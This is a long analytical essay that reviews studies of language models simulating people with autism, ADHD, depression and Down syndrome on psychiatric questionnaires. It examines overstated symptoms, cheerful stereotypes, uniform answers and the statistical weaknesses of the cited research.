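A stereotype can also make someone's life look easier than it is. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B to write social media posts as disabled personas, such as "a person with autism", "a person with blindness" or "a person with depression". Each model wrote 360 posts, in which the person introduced themselves and then described their day, their feelings or their experience of disability. Bombieri and colleagues compared these with about 1,250 Reddit posts by disabled people, 174 of them from the site's autism forum.

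A program that scores the emotional tone of words classified 96 to 99.7% of the simulated posts as positive, depending on the model, and 53% of the real posts as negative. A second program detected signs of depression in nearly half of the real posts but in none of GPT-4o-mini's, although a sixth of those were supposed to come from a person with depression.

In Keough's study, the same GPT-4o-mini scored almost 5 points too high on the depression questionnaire when it played ordinary Americans. A model can evidently overstate symptoms when it fills in a form and leave them out when it writes freely. Similarly, the simulated students with no ADHD in their prompts scored high on the self-report but showed few symptoms in their writing.

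The comparison with Reddit probably exaggerates the difference, because people tend to be upbeat when they introduce themselves on social media, while many who post in a depression forum are looking for help. The models' posts were also almost all positive when the prompt said only "a person", which suggests that much of the cheerfulness is unrelated to disability.

In the simulated posts, personas with a disability label used more words associated with sadness and fewer associated with joy than personas without one. They also wrote more about struggle, pride and inclusion, and less about careers, travel and fun. Their posts were still much more cheerful than those of real disabled people on Reddit, so the direction of the error depends on the comparison group, as it did with the depression scores.

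These results combine all the disabilities, so they don't show how large the effect is for autism. However, Bombieri and colleagues quote one simulated autistic person alongside a real one. Gemini's character finds loud noises, bright lights and certain textures hard to bear and needs quiet time after seeing people, but is also "incredibly proud" and credits autism with "unique perspectives and talents". The real person feels constantly overwhelmed, is always close to a meltdown and can hardly face a simple task. The simulated post mentions more traits of autism than the real one but conveys much less distress.

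A flattering portrayal can raise an autism score. Gemini's character is "highly detail-oriented", which is meant as a compliment, but attention to detail raises the score on the Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ). A persona based on the stereotype of the gifted autistic person could therefore score too high without seeming impaired.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, found flattering portrayals in conversation as well. Down syndrome is a genetic condition that causes intellectual disability and often affects speech. It is very different from autism, but it has a well-known positive stereotype, that people who have it are always cheerful and affectionate. Wu and colleagues studied Persona-L, a program that lets designers create and chat with a simulated person with Down syndrome, whose answers are based on material from public sources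 about real people's lives.

Ten caregivers and specialists, including speech therapists and teachers, each created three personas and talked with one. They found much of the content accurate, such as references to visual schedules and checklists. But the personas were constantly happy, and several participants said they lacked the bad moods, frustrations and struggles seen in real life. The personas also spoke in long, polished sentences. One participant judged their speech at least three standard deviations above a realistic level.

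By this account, the simulation made people with Down syndrome seem less impaired than they are. A questionnaire on their communication difficulties would probably have shown a negative signed error. The cheerfulness may come partly from Persona-L's design, which deliberately emphasises abilities over deficits.

Wu and colleagues added a detector that highlights stereotyped sentences. It performed almost perfectly on test sentences about Down syndrome, but there were only 34 of them, and most of the Down syndrome examples in the dataset came from GPT-4. The detector also examines one sentence at a time, so it can miss a stereotype that appears only across several answers. For example, one cheerful remark about enjoying music is harmless, but giving every answer the same cheerful tone is a stereotype.

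No one with Down syndrome took part, and caregivers have expectations of their own. One thought being a waiter was realistic only for someone "very high functioning". The caregivers' judgement that the speech was too fluent is credible because they hear people with Down syndrome speak every day, but they may be less reliable about what those people feel or could achieve. Relatives' opinions about autistic people have the same weakness.

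### Autism scores without an autistic persona

A language model will answer the Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ) even when it isn't asked to portray an autistic person. These answers matter because a persona's score reflects both the persona's description and how the model tends to answer without one.

Rizvi and colleagues gave the AQ to the four models in their study, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters and are small by current standards. All four scored below 26, the study's threshold for possible autism. The researchers suggest that the models may have absorbed the stigma around autism and learned to distance themselves from it. A simpler explanation is that most people also score below 26, so a model that answered like an average person would too. The paper doesn't give the prompt for this test. The researchers treat the scores as the models' descriptions of themselves, but they also mention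 prompting the models to emulate particular perspectives, so some or all of the scores may come from personas.

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) tested larger models and got very different results. They treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients, asking about their early years, relationships and fears before giving them a long series of questionnaires. They did not tell the models to be autistic. Each model answered the AQ once with one question per message and once with all 50 questions together. The researchers used the usual threshold of 32.

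| Model | AQ score, one question at a time | AQ score, all questions together |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, extended thinking | 31 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, standard | 16 | 7 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 25 | 24 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 38 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 21 | 30 |

Three of the 12 scores are above 32, and five are above the lower threshold of 26. The highest score, 40, and one of the lower ones, 15, come from the same version of Grok.

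When ChatGPT and Grok were given a whole questionnaire at once, they often identified it and then tended to give healthy-looking answers. This is consistent with ChatGPT's lower scores in the second column, but not with the jump in Grok 4 Fast's scores. Khadangi and colleagues report only one score for each combination, so it's hard to tell how much of the variation is due to chance.

Random answering could plausibly explain the AQ scores in the twenties, but not Gemini 3.0 Pro's 38 or ChatGPT's 7. Two of the four answers to each question count towards autism, so a model that answered at random would average 25, almost exactly what Grok 4 Expert scored. Random answering would give a score of 26 or more about 44% of the time, but 32 or more only about 3% of the time.

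The therapy setting may have raised some of the scores. In a separate test, Khadangi and colleagues varied the therapist's manner and measured anxiety. Scores were moderate or severe in 80% of sessions with a warm therapist, 96% with one who used cognitive therapy, and none with a neutral one. They didn't repeat this test with the AQ, but their scores still shouldn't be taken as the models' answers to a plain request. This may partly explain why the scores differ from those of Rizvi and colleagues. The two studies also used different models.

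ADHD scores also depended on how the questions were presented. When ChatGPT was given one question at a time, the standard and extended-thinking versions both scored positive for four of the six symptoms on the ASRS Screener, enough for a positive result. Neither version reached that threshold when given the whole questionnaire at once.

Models therefore start from different scores before they are given an autistic persona. Suppose a researcher tells Gemini 3.0 Pro to answer as an autistic adult and it scores 38. That would be a believable score for an autistic person, but the model scored 38 in Khadangi and colleagues' study without any mention of autism, so the label might have had no effect. If ChatGPT went from 7 to 38, the label would clearly have changed its answers a great deal.

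Researchers can separate the two by giving the same model a control persona that is identical except for the diagnosis, with the questions in the same format:

effect of the label = score with the label − score without it

The default student in the ADHD experiments served as a control, and its high self-report score was one of the most informative results. A control would also be useful when the model reads a real person's interview before completing the AQ, since the model may give its usual answers to questions the interview doesn't cover.

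## Why a model given little information describes a typical patient

When a prompt specifies only "moderate depression," the model has to answer all nine PHQ-9 items from those two words. *The Average Patient* proposes that the model answers each item as a typical patient with that condition and severity would. This average-patient hypothesis would explain why simulated patients are so alike, why they have so many symptoms, and why their total scores tend to exceed the stated severity.

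### From typical answers to high totals

Each item k has a typical level ℓₖ(s) for a given severity s, and the model picks that level with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate. If the model departs from the typical answer 5% of the time on each item, at least 55% of its nine-item questionnaires at a given severity will be identical.

Every PHQ-9 item is a core symptom of depression, so the simplest version of the hypothesis gives all nine the same level, which is 1 for mild, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe:

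predicted total = 9 × level

A mild persona should therefore score 9, at the top of the mild band (5–9). A moderate one should score 18, four points above the moderate band (10–14), and a severe one should score 27, the maximum. "Moderately severe" falls between two answer options, so this version makes no prediction for it.

The moderate prediction is too high because real people rarely have every symptom. A total of 10 to 14 averages 1.1 to 1.6 points per item, and people usually reach it with some symptoms at 2 or 3 and others at 0. A model that reports all nine symptoms can't score below 9, so it can't produce most of the scores in the mild band.

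The observed medians for moderate and severe personas, 17 and 25, are close to the predictions, but the median for mild personas is 12 instead of the predicted 9. Only GPT-4.1 had a median of 9 for mild personas, while Phi-4's was 17. The general form of the hypothesis allows a total of 12, because the typical level may differ between items. For example, three items could be at level 2 and six at level 1. But some combination of levels would fit almost any total, so the totals are weak evidence for the hypothesis.

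Individual answers provide a stricter test. *The Average Patient* gave ten models one PHQ-9 item at a time and recorded the probability of each answer. The models' most likely answer matched the severity word on 63 to 85% of items, compared with 48 to 56% for the most common answer among real people with similar totals. When the prompt described only the effect on daily life, the models' figure was 56 to 81%. A single level for all items is therefore a fair approximation of the models' answers, with many exceptions.

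The same arithmetic may help explain why moderate ADHD personas varied so much between models. The ADHD Index has two middle answers, and the models may have picked different ones.

### The information budget

*The Average Patient* also derives a limit on how much simulated patients can differ from one another. The limit uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a choice among four equally likely options has two. For a persona Π and a set of answers X:

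H(X) ≤ I(Π; X) + Σ H(Xₖ | Π) ≤ H(Π) + Σ H(Xₖ | Π)

H(X) measures how much the simulated questionnaires vary. I(Π; X) is the information in the persona that affects the answers. It can't exceed H(Π), which is all the information that distinguishes one persona from another. H(Xₖ | Π) is the randomness left in the answer to item k once the persona is fixed, and Σ adds this up over the items.

A persona that specifies only one of four severities carries at most two bits of information. Any further difference between two simulated patients must come from chance. Completely random PHQ-9 answers would carry 18 bits, two for each of the nine items. A set of 400 different client descriptions carries up to 8.6 bits, which is enough for every client to answer differently, but only if the details affect the model's answers.

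This inequality holds for any simulator, so it doesn't by itself explain why simulated patients are alike. A model given only the words "moderate depression" could pick a different realistic combination of symptoms each time, and its patients would then vary as much as real ones. A short persona makes simulated patients alike only because the model's answers also contain little randomness.

*The Average Patient* measured this randomness by running each severity persona 50 times. The average entropy of a single answer ranged from 0.29 bits for GPT-5.2 to 0.73 bits for GPT-4o. For real people with the same total scores, it was 1.15 to 1.51 bits. Over nine items, these values allow the equivalent of 6 to 97 equally likely answer patterns per persona for the models and about 1,300 to 12,500 for people. These figures are approximate because 50 questionnaires are too few to capture rare answers.

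The models' answers were even more predictable when they answered one item at a time, with an average entropy of 0.03 to 0.44 bits. Some of the extra variety in full questionnaires probably comes from the model's own earlier answers. The first answer correlated with the rest of the questionnaire at 0.27 to 0.62 after adjusting for the item and the stated severity. When the first answer is high, later answers therefore tend to be high too, which changes the total score more than the mix of symptoms.

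### Where the typical patient comes from

One possible cause is that the model makes a separate best guess for each item. Real people in the moderate band have 6.6 of the nine symptoms on average, so most symptoms are more likely to be present than absent. A model that always picks the more likely option will therefore report nearly all of them. But a patient with all nine can be unusual even if each symptom is common. If each symptom occurred independently in 73% of patients, only about 6% would have all nine.

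This can't be the whole explanation, because most models' answers also include thoughts of death or self-harm, which most real people with similar totals don't have. A model that gave the most likely answer for a real person would usually leave them out.

The models may instead have learned what depression looks like from clear clinical cases. Textbooks and diagnostic criteria list the full set of symptoms, including suicidal thoughts, and probably give less space to borderline cases. This would also explain why the models left out fainting and hoarding, which are less typical of the simulated conditions. *The Average Patient* doesn't test this explanation, which would require comparing models trained on different text. One of its experiments removed the word "depression" from the prompt, but that isn't enough, since a model can still recognise the condition from the questionnaire.

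Another possible explanation is a shortage of first-person accounts. Wang and colleagues tested this in part, though not with symptom questionnaires. Their clearest result was for White people. In 23 of 24 comparisons, the models' answers were closer to outsiders' imitations of White people than to White people's own answers. White Americans write a great deal online, so the problem is probably how people use the label rather than a lack of text by the group.

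Neither explanation accounts for similar results outside clinical research. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) cites work in which simulations of ordinary people often collapsed into an "average persona". This suggests a more general cause, such as the way developers turn a language model into a chatbot.

Part of that process is preference training, in which raters choose between pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to favour the more typical of two equally correct answers. If so, preference training would reward typical answers even if it captured the raters' preferences perfectly.

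*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model's answers stayed varied while it learned from examples, then became more uniform during preference training. Afterwards, for 40 to 79% of the questions in a test of factual knowledge, all of the model's answers meant the same thing. Some uniformity is desirable on such a test because factual questions usually have one right answer, but it is not desirable in a group of simulated patients.

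Training doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that models could be more or less varied than the target, depending on the model and the data. The most direct test of training's effect would be to give the same model the PHQ-9 before and after preference training. *The Average Patient* leaves the role of training to future work.

### People who imitate patients

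If an outsider's knowledge of an illness were enough to produce these answers, people who pretend to be ill should give them too. *The Average Patient* checked this with existing data from 154 university students who had completed the PCL-5, a questionnaire that rates 20 post-traumatic symptoms from 0 to 4. Of these, 69 had had a psychological or physical injury, 46 were uninjured and answered honestly, and 39 were uninjured but pretended to be injured to get a tuition deduction. The 17 models played the same three roles.

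The students who were pretending to be injured answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals (95% interval 0.75 to 1.03), so there may be no difference. For models playing an injured student, the ratio was at most 0.37, and GPT-4.1 never answered "not at all".

The ratios make the gap in actual symptoms look larger than it is, because the models' totals were high and injured students with high totals also lack few symptoms. At equal totals, the models reported 0.7 to 2.8 more symptoms than injured students did, while the students who were pretending reported 0.6 more. By this count, the best models were about as realistic as the students who were pretending. However, the ratios still differed within the range of totals common among those students, with at most 0.43 for the models and 0.87 for the students.

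A standard check for exaggeration, which counts extreme answers about rarely reported symptoms, missed the problem. It flagged 12% of the injured students and 5% of those pretending, but no simulated patients from 14 of the 17 models. Patients simulated by those 14 models reported almost every symptom but seldom gave the extreme answers that the check counts.

The models did exaggerate when prompted to fake an injury. Fifteen of them scored 4 to 29 points higher, out of 80, than they had as genuine patients. The students who faked an injury scored about 3 points lower than the injured ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

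A lack of first-hand experience therefore doesn't make people report nearly every symptom. The students could draw on their own lives, and each chose what kind of injury to imagine, which may have helped them decide what to leave out. But this is a single study with only 39 imitators, and it concerns trauma.

### People told to feign ADHD

In *Public perceptions of adult ADHD* (2020), Godfrey, Fuermaier and colleagues had 105 healthy adults complete the CAARS as though they had ADHD. They told the participants that the most convincing one would win a tablet computer and that exaggerating the symptoms would hurt their chances. They compared these participants' scores with those of 98 diagnosed adults and 117 healthy adults who answered honestly.

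| CAARS scale (maximum score) | Adults with ADHD | Healthy adults feigning ADHD | Healthy adults answering honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All diagnostic symptoms (54) | 30.5 | 38.5 | 12.2 |
| Hyperactivity and impulsivity (27) | 12.5 | 19.2 | 5.7 |
| Inattention (27) | 18.1 | 19.3 | 6.5 |
| Problems with self-concept (18) | 11.9 | 8.4 | 5.3 |

The feigners' total was 8 points too high, or about one standard deviation, mostly because they overstated hyperactivity and impulsivity. They understated problems with self-concept, such as low confidence. On a separate questionnaire about daily life, they reported nearly twice as much risky behaviour as the patients. One would expect this pattern from outsiders, because they see restlessness more easily than self-doubt.

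Some of the difference may come from the choice of patients. Nearly half had the mainly inattentive form of ADHD, and only one had the mainly hyperactive form. The patients were also about seven years older than the feigners, and hyperactivity tends to fade with age.

Among the feigners who overstated symptoms, those who scored higher on a quiz about ADHD were generally no more accurate. A language model's extensive knowledge of ADHD may likewise not be enough to make its portrayal realistic.

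Becke, Tucha and colleagues (2021), in *Non-credible symptom report in the clinical evaluation of adult ADHD*, found much less overstatement. They asked 242 people to feign ADHD believably, again with a tablet as the prize, and compared them with patients from the same German clinic that Godfrey and colleagues used. This table shows how often a randomly chosen feigner would score higher than a randomly chosen patient, where 50% means no difference. The figures for Godfrey and colleagues are calculated from their published test statistics.

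| CAARS scale | Godfrey and colleagues | Becke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All diagnostic symptoms | 76% | 54% |
| Hyperactivity and impulsivity | 82% | 62% |
| Inattention | 58% | 41% |

In both studies, the feigners overstated hyperactivity more than inattention, but only those in the earlier study had clearly higher totals. Becke and colleagues explicitly asked for believable answers, and their feigners were younger and mostly women, but it isn't clear whether any of this explains the difference. *Malingering and Stimulant Medications Abuse, Misuse and Diversion*, a review of the research on faking ADHD, also concludes that some feigners report more hyperactivity than patients do, but not by enough to identify them.

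The trauma and ADHD studies agree only in part. The students feigning an injury and the feigners in Becke and colleagues' study had totals close to those of real patients, so people imitating an illness don't always overstate its symptoms. The ADHD studies don't report how many symptoms feigners left out, so they can't show whether people omit symptoms as realistically when feigning ADHD as when feigning trauma.

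The two ADHD studies also don't show whether models imitate ADHD worse than people do, because neither included a model. The high-intensity ADHD personas scored about 10 points out of 36 above real patients, a proportionally larger gap than Godfrey and colleagues found for people feigning ADHD. But the prompts for those personas described frequent symptoms, while the feigners had to rely on their own idea of ADHD.

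Becke and colleagues' study suggests a fairer comparison. They wrote 12 questionnaire items that few real patients endorse, such as being inattentive only at certain times of the week. People feigning ADHD had a median score of 17 out of 36 on these items, compared with 11 for patients and 2 for healthy adults. Becke and colleagues don't publish the items, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training. Giving the items to simulated people with ADHD would show whether they report symptoms that real patients usually don't.

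Feigning can also distort the human scores that researchers use as a benchmark. *Malingering in ADHD behavioral rating scales* notes that the ASRS has no way of detecting it. If some real respondents exaggerate, comparing a simulation with them will make its overstatement look smaller than it is. Godfrey and colleagues excluded 29 of 127 diagnosed adults for failing tests designed to detect faked impairment. But the effect on average scores may be small, because in Becke and colleagues' study, patients who failed such tests scored no higher on the CAARS than the others.

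## Answers simulated from 26 adults' interviews

Chiappone and colleagues gave two models a real person's written account of their own attention, habits and social life, then compared the models' questionnaire answers with that person's. The models therefore didn't have to invent a patient, as people who feign ADHD and models given only a severity word do. This is the most direct test so far of whether simulations overstate ADHD and autistic traits. The researchers concluded that they don't, but their published figures support a weaker conclusion.

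### Participants and prompts

In May 2025, 26 Italian volunteers answered the 29 interview questions and filled in the ASRS, BAARS-IV, AQ and RAADS-R on a website. They were 21 to 36 years old, and 19 were women. The researchers recruited them mainly through university networks and social media. The researchers also asked about neurodevelopmental diagnoses, but the paper doesn't give the number of participants who had one.

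Many of the adults had marked traits. The researchers placed 11 of the 26 in a high-scoring group, for people who scored above the 95th percentile on at least three of the four questionnaires. If those percentiles refer to the general population, at most one person in 15 would qualify.

To write the interview, the researchers listed the typical symptoms of ADHD, autism and cognitive disengagement syndrome, and worked out how the same difficulty might arise differently in each. They then wrote questions that each target one symptom of one condition, such as interrupting people, taking jokes literally or feeling mentally slow. Two specialists who didn't know the purpose of the study approved the questions.

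The models were GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model from Alibaba that reasons step by step before answering. The first prompt contained the interview, the question "What kind of person emerges from this interview?", and an instruction to make plausible inferences instead of paraphrasing. The second prompt instructed the model to take on the role of that person and answer a whole questionnaire, giving only numbers. All the materials were in Italian.

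### How close the answers came

This table shows the normalised mean absolute error (MAE), where 0 is perfect, and the percentage of answers that matched the person's exactly. The last column shows how often GPT-4o repeated its answer when the researchers reran the simulation.

| Questionnaire | Error: GPT-4o / Qwen3 / random | Exact matches: GPT-4o / Qwen3 / random | GPT-4o matching itself |
|---|---|---|---|
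| ASRS | 0.20 / 0.21 / 0.42 | 42% / 39% / 18% | 80% |
| BAARS-IV | 0.20 / 0.21 / 0.43 | 49% / 50% / 27% | 87% |
| AQ | 0.33 / 0.37 / 0.50 | 67% / 63% / 50% | 81% |
| RAADS-R | 0.28 / 0.33 / 0.46 | 49% / 44% / 27% | 77% |
| Average error | 0.25 / 0.28 / 0.45 | – | – |

Both models were much more accurate than random answering on every questionnaire. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate overall, although Qwen3 scores far higher on a general test of reasoning. Extra reasoning had helped several models match a severity word to the right PHQ-9 band, but it gave Qwen3 no visible advantage here. The two models differ in too many other ways to say why.

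GPT-4o gave the same answer in repeated runs on 80% of ASRS items but matched the real person's answer on only 42%. Most of its errors therefore did not come from chance variation between runs, and averaging many runs would not remove them. The 42% is harder to judge, because people also change some of their answers when they retake a questionnaire, and the participants took each one only once.

A simulation can easily beat random answers and still be no more accurate than a guess that ignores the individual. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024; not the team that simulated the student group project) simulated 1,052 American adults. On a personality test scored from 1 to 5, random answers were off by 0.95 points on average. Predicting the group's average score for everybody reduced the error to 0.65, and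 so did a simulation given only each person's demographic details.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality scores that language models predicted from people's own writing. The average error was often low because the predictions stayed close to typical human scores or to the model's own default. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

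Even the group average would be fairly easy to beat in Chiappone and colleagues' sample, which combines people with very marked traits and people with few. A model that identified only which kind of person had written the interview could predict high scores for the first and low scores for the second. To show that it had captured an individual, it would also have to distinguish between people within each group.

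### Attention to detail

The simulations did worst on the AQ's Attention to Detail section. GPT-4o had an error of 0.44 there, compared with 0.40 for random answers and 0.37 for Qwen3. Chiappone and colleagues suggest that people seldom reveal this trait when they describe themselves. The AQ questions are about noticing things like number plates or small sounds, whereas the closest interview question is about getting so absorbed in details that one misses the wider context.

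However, GPT-4o probably wasn't worse than guessing. Half the possible answers to each AQ item score a point, so the error for random answers should be close to 0.50 on every part of the AQ. The published values range from 0.40 for Attention to Detail to 0.61 for Imagination.

Each of those values covers 260 answers (26 people and ten items), and random answers generated separately for each person would very rarely give values so far from 0.50. Such values could easily occur if the researchers generated one set of random answers and compared it with all 26 people, since a lucky guess would then count many times. The RAADS-R results also suggest that one set was reused, because random answers on the Language subscale have a normalised error of 0.57, above the highest expected value of 0.50.

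Qwen3 did better than chance (0.50) on Attention to Detail, while GPT-4o's advantage over chance was small enough to be luck. The interviews evidently gave GPT-4o little useful information about this trait, but there is no good evidence that they misled the model.

### High and low scorers

Chiappone and colleagues also calculated the errors separately for people with high and low scores. These are the average errors per item, in points:

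| Questionnaire | GPT-4o, high scorers | GPT-4o, low scorers | Qwen3, high scorers | Qwen3, low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| BAARS-IV | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| RAADS-R | 1.02 | 0.73 | 1.05 | 0.96 |

The paper gives the group sizes as 11 and 15, but these averages are consistent with the overall results only if the groups had 10 and 16 people.

Both models made larger errors for high scorers than for low scorers on the BAARS-IV and the RAADS-R. The gap was largest for hyperactivity on the BAARS-IV, where GPT-4o was off by 0.90 points per item for high scorers and 0.29 for low scorers. For high scorers' sensory and motor traits on the RAADS-R, Qwen3's error was 1.32, barely better than the 1.36 for random answers. On the ASRS, errors hardly differed between the two groups, and on the AQ, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate for high scorers.

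The researchers suggest that marked traits are rarer or more varied in the models' training data. A simpler possibility is that someone with few symptoms answers "never" to many of the questions, so a model that also answers "never" will usually be right, even if its answers reflect little else about that person. A baseline that always chose the lowest answer would reveal this, but the random baseline can't, because it chooses "never" no more often than any other answer.

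The models may also have erred in opposite directions for the two groups, for example if they placed everyone too close to the middle of the scale. In that case, the larger errors for high scorers might mean that the models understated marked traits. The paper doesn't include the signed errors for each group, which would show whether this happened.

The RAADS-R is also hard to answer from the interview, because its scoring depends on when a trait began and the interview does not cover childhood. A trait that a person has always had scores 3 points, and one that appeared after the age of 16 scores 2. Because autism begins early in life, a model might treat every trait it finds as lifelong, which would add a point each time the person answered "only now". Chiappone and colleagues note that GPT-4o still gave coherent answers, and they regard this as a sign that it can infer a plausible developmental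 history. But a plausible history may differ from the person's actual one, and on this questionnaire that difference affects the score.

### Did the models inflate the traits?

According to Chiappone and colleagues, the models adjusted to each interview "without defaulting to inflations or stereotyped exaggerations". Low absolute errors can't show that the models avoided inflation, because they don't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. The only remaining evidence on inflation is the comparison of group averages, which found no significant difference on the ASRS, BAARS-IV and RAADS-R.

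The AQ scores did differ, and for Qwen3 the differences contradict the conclusion. Qwen3 scored higher than the real participants by 1.9 points on Social Skill, 2.1 on Communication and 1.5 on Imagination, each out of 10. All three differences were statistically significant. The published variances imply that Qwen3's total AQ score was about 6 points too high, out of 50. GPT-4o also scored higher on the same three subscales, by 0.3, 1.3 and 0.5 points, but differences of that size could be due to chance.

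The research on advice to autistic users suggested that simulations might exaggerate difficulties with social skill and switching attention. Qwen3 exaggerated difficulties with social skill, but on Attention Switching, the averages for the participants and the two models were within about 0.4 points of one another.

For the other three questionnaires, the question is how large a difference the test could have missed. The researchers used an analysis of variance that treated the real answers, GPT-4o's and Qwen3's as coming from three unrelated groups of 26 people. Its residual variance, which measures how much total scores vary within the groups, gives the uncertainty of the difference between any two averages:

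95% margin = 1.99 × √(2 × residual variance / 26)

For the ASRS, the residual variance is 298.9. Its square root is 4.8 points, which gives a margin of about 9.5 points in either direction.

The paper doesn't give the three averages, but the same tables show roughly how far apart they were. The sum of squares between groups (SS) is 26 times the sum of the squared distances of the three averages from their overall mean, so the largest gap between any two averages must lie between √(1.5 × SS / 26) and √(2 × SS / 26).

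| Questionnaire | Width of the scale | Largest gap between two of the three averages | 95% margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | 72 points | 1.7 to 2.0 | ±9.5 |
| BAARS-IV | 81 points | 7.8 to 9.0 | ±11.5 |
| AQ | 50 points | 5.8 to 6.7 | ±5.6 |
| RAADS-R | 240 points | 11.6 to 13.4 | ±25 |

The ASRS result is the most favourable to the researchers' conclusion. Both models' average scores were within 2 points of the participants' average, even though GPT-4o's errors on individual items added up to about 14 points per person. Its overstatements and understatements must have almost cancelled out.

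Even so, a margin of 9.5 points equals about half a step on every ASRS item. Depending on the exact averages, the data are compatible with a model that overstates ADHD symptoms by 7.5 to 11.5 points. The healthy adults who feigned ADHD for Godfrey and colleagues scored 8 points too high on a 54-point scale, which is about 15% of that scale, while 9.5 points is 13% of the ASRS scale. On the RAADS-R, an average error of 25 points could have gone undetected.

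The BAARS-IV result is less reassuring because the three averages were so far apart that at least one model must have been 4.5 points or more away from the participants. The published figures don't show which model it was or whether it scored too high or too low.

A paired comparison of each person's real and simulated totals would probably have reduced this uncertainty. The reduction depends on the correlation between the two totals, which the paper doesn't report. A correlation of 0.8 would shrink the margin for the ASRS from 9.5 points to about 4.4, and a correlation of 0.5 would shrink it to about 7. Pairing could also have changed the conclusion about the BAARS-IV, because with a correlation of 0.8, any difference above about 5 points would be statistically significant.

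The claim about stereotypes has even less support, because the analysis doesn't measure stereotyping. The researchers didn't check whether the simulated high scorers were more alike than the real ones, or whether a simulation's answers included typical symptoms that the real person lacked.

### The finding attributed to Park and colleagues

Park and colleagues don't report that their simulations overestimated traits or symptoms, although Chiappone and colleagues attribute an "overestimation bias" to them and present their own result as evidence against it. Participants in Park and colleagues' study answered questions about social attitudes and personality and took part in economic games and experiments, but filled in no questionnaires about ADHD or autism. The personality results are correlations and absolute errors, neither of which could show that scores were too high.

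The closest result to overestimation in their paper is in the June 2026 version, where simulated participants in five experiments reacted too strongly to the difference between conditions. Effects in the interview-based simulations were typically 5.2 times as large as those in real people. This measure divides the difference between two conditions by the spread of the answers, so it can be inflated simply because simulated people's answers vary too little. It doesn't show whether their scores are too high overall.

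The mistake may come from confusing two sources. In their review of earlier work, Chiappone and colleagues describe a study by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 overestimated the effects of social science experiments. The concern about exaggerated symptoms is still reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from studies of depression, eating disorders and ADHD personas.

### What the interview contributed

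Every simulation in the study included an interview. The researchers never asked GPT-4o or Qwen3 to answer from a short description alone, such as "a 25-year-old woman" or "a 25-year-old woman with ADHD". The study therefore can't show that interviews reduce overstatement. Without them, GPT-4o's average ASRS score might have been just as accurate, and Qwen3 might have overstated AQ scores by much more.

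It is also unclear how much the models had to infer. The researchers avoided copying questionnaire items, but many of the interview questions ask about symptoms the ASRS also covers, including trouble organising tasks, interrupting people, restlessness when expected to sit still, and difficulty waiting in a queue. Someone who writes in the interview that they always leave things until the last minute, and then reports frequent trouble with organisation on the ASRS, has given the same information twice, so the model only has to turn the first answer into a number.

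Converting a person's statements into numbers is much easier than working out symptoms the person never mentioned, though models given a severity word often choose numbers that are too high. The poor result on Attention to Detail, which the interview barely covers, fits the idea that the models relied on direct statements. GPT-4o's RAADS-R results fit it less well, because its largest errors were on the Circumscribed Interests subscale even though two interview questions ask about absorbing interests.

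The interview may also work less well for people with few symptoms. Nearly all the questions are about difficulties, and the researchers acknowledge that someone without a particular difficulty may have little to write. When the answer is a brief "no", the model must rely on its own assumptions about how often such a person loses focus or feels restless. The long list of questions about distraction and missed social cues could influence those assumptions by suggesting that the respondent may have ADHD or autism.

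One of Chiappone and colleagues' stated aims was to find out whether models interpret negative answers correctly, since "no" in an interview doesn't always mean zero on a questionnaire. The results don't show whether the models do, because they don't separate the items for which the person had denied a difficulty.

### Later studies

Nobody seems to have repeated the study with other participants or newer models. Two later projects are related, but both concern mood and anxiety.

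In one part of *The Average Patient*, seven models played depressed patients in an interview with a fixed set of questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 then filled in the PHQ-9 from the transcripts, but neither rated patients it had played. When the persona specified only the severity of depression, the raters found all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts in at least 97.5% of the interviews. Between 49% and 85% of real people with the same total scores report all eight.

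The models also played patients whose symptoms came from real people's questionnaire answers. These simulated patients varied less than the real people, but interviews with the severity personas were 2.9 to 4.6 times less varied than interviews with these patients. Interviews with twelve ready-made patient personas, from a set called TalkDep, were 1.6 to 2.2 times less varied.

Giving a model information about a particular person therefore makes its simulated patients less alike, at least for depression. But the models in this test were given the person's symptom answers, while those in Chiappone and colleagues' study had to infer them from a written account, so one result can't confirm the other.

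*Developing Virtual Personas from User-Level Social Media Data* (2026) also starts from real people's writing, in this case the posting histories of Italian Reddit users who reported depression or anxiety. The researchers based personas on these histories, with and without added clinical detail, and compared the resulting symptom profiles with human judgement. This comparison shows whether a profile seems right to a reader, but not whether the person would have given those answers.

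### A study that could settle the question

A better study would give the same model different amounts of information about the same people, while keeping the questionnaires and the rest of the prompt unchanged.

| What the model reads | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Age and sex | The scores the model gives by default |
| Age, sex and diagnosis | How much the label changes those scores |
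| The interview questions without the answers | Whether the questions alone make the model expect symptoms |
| The interview of another participant with a similar total score | Whether the model captures the individual or only the severity |
| The person's interview, minus any question about the symptom being scored | How much of the accuracy comes from repeating direct statements |
| The full interview | How much the interview reduces overstatement |

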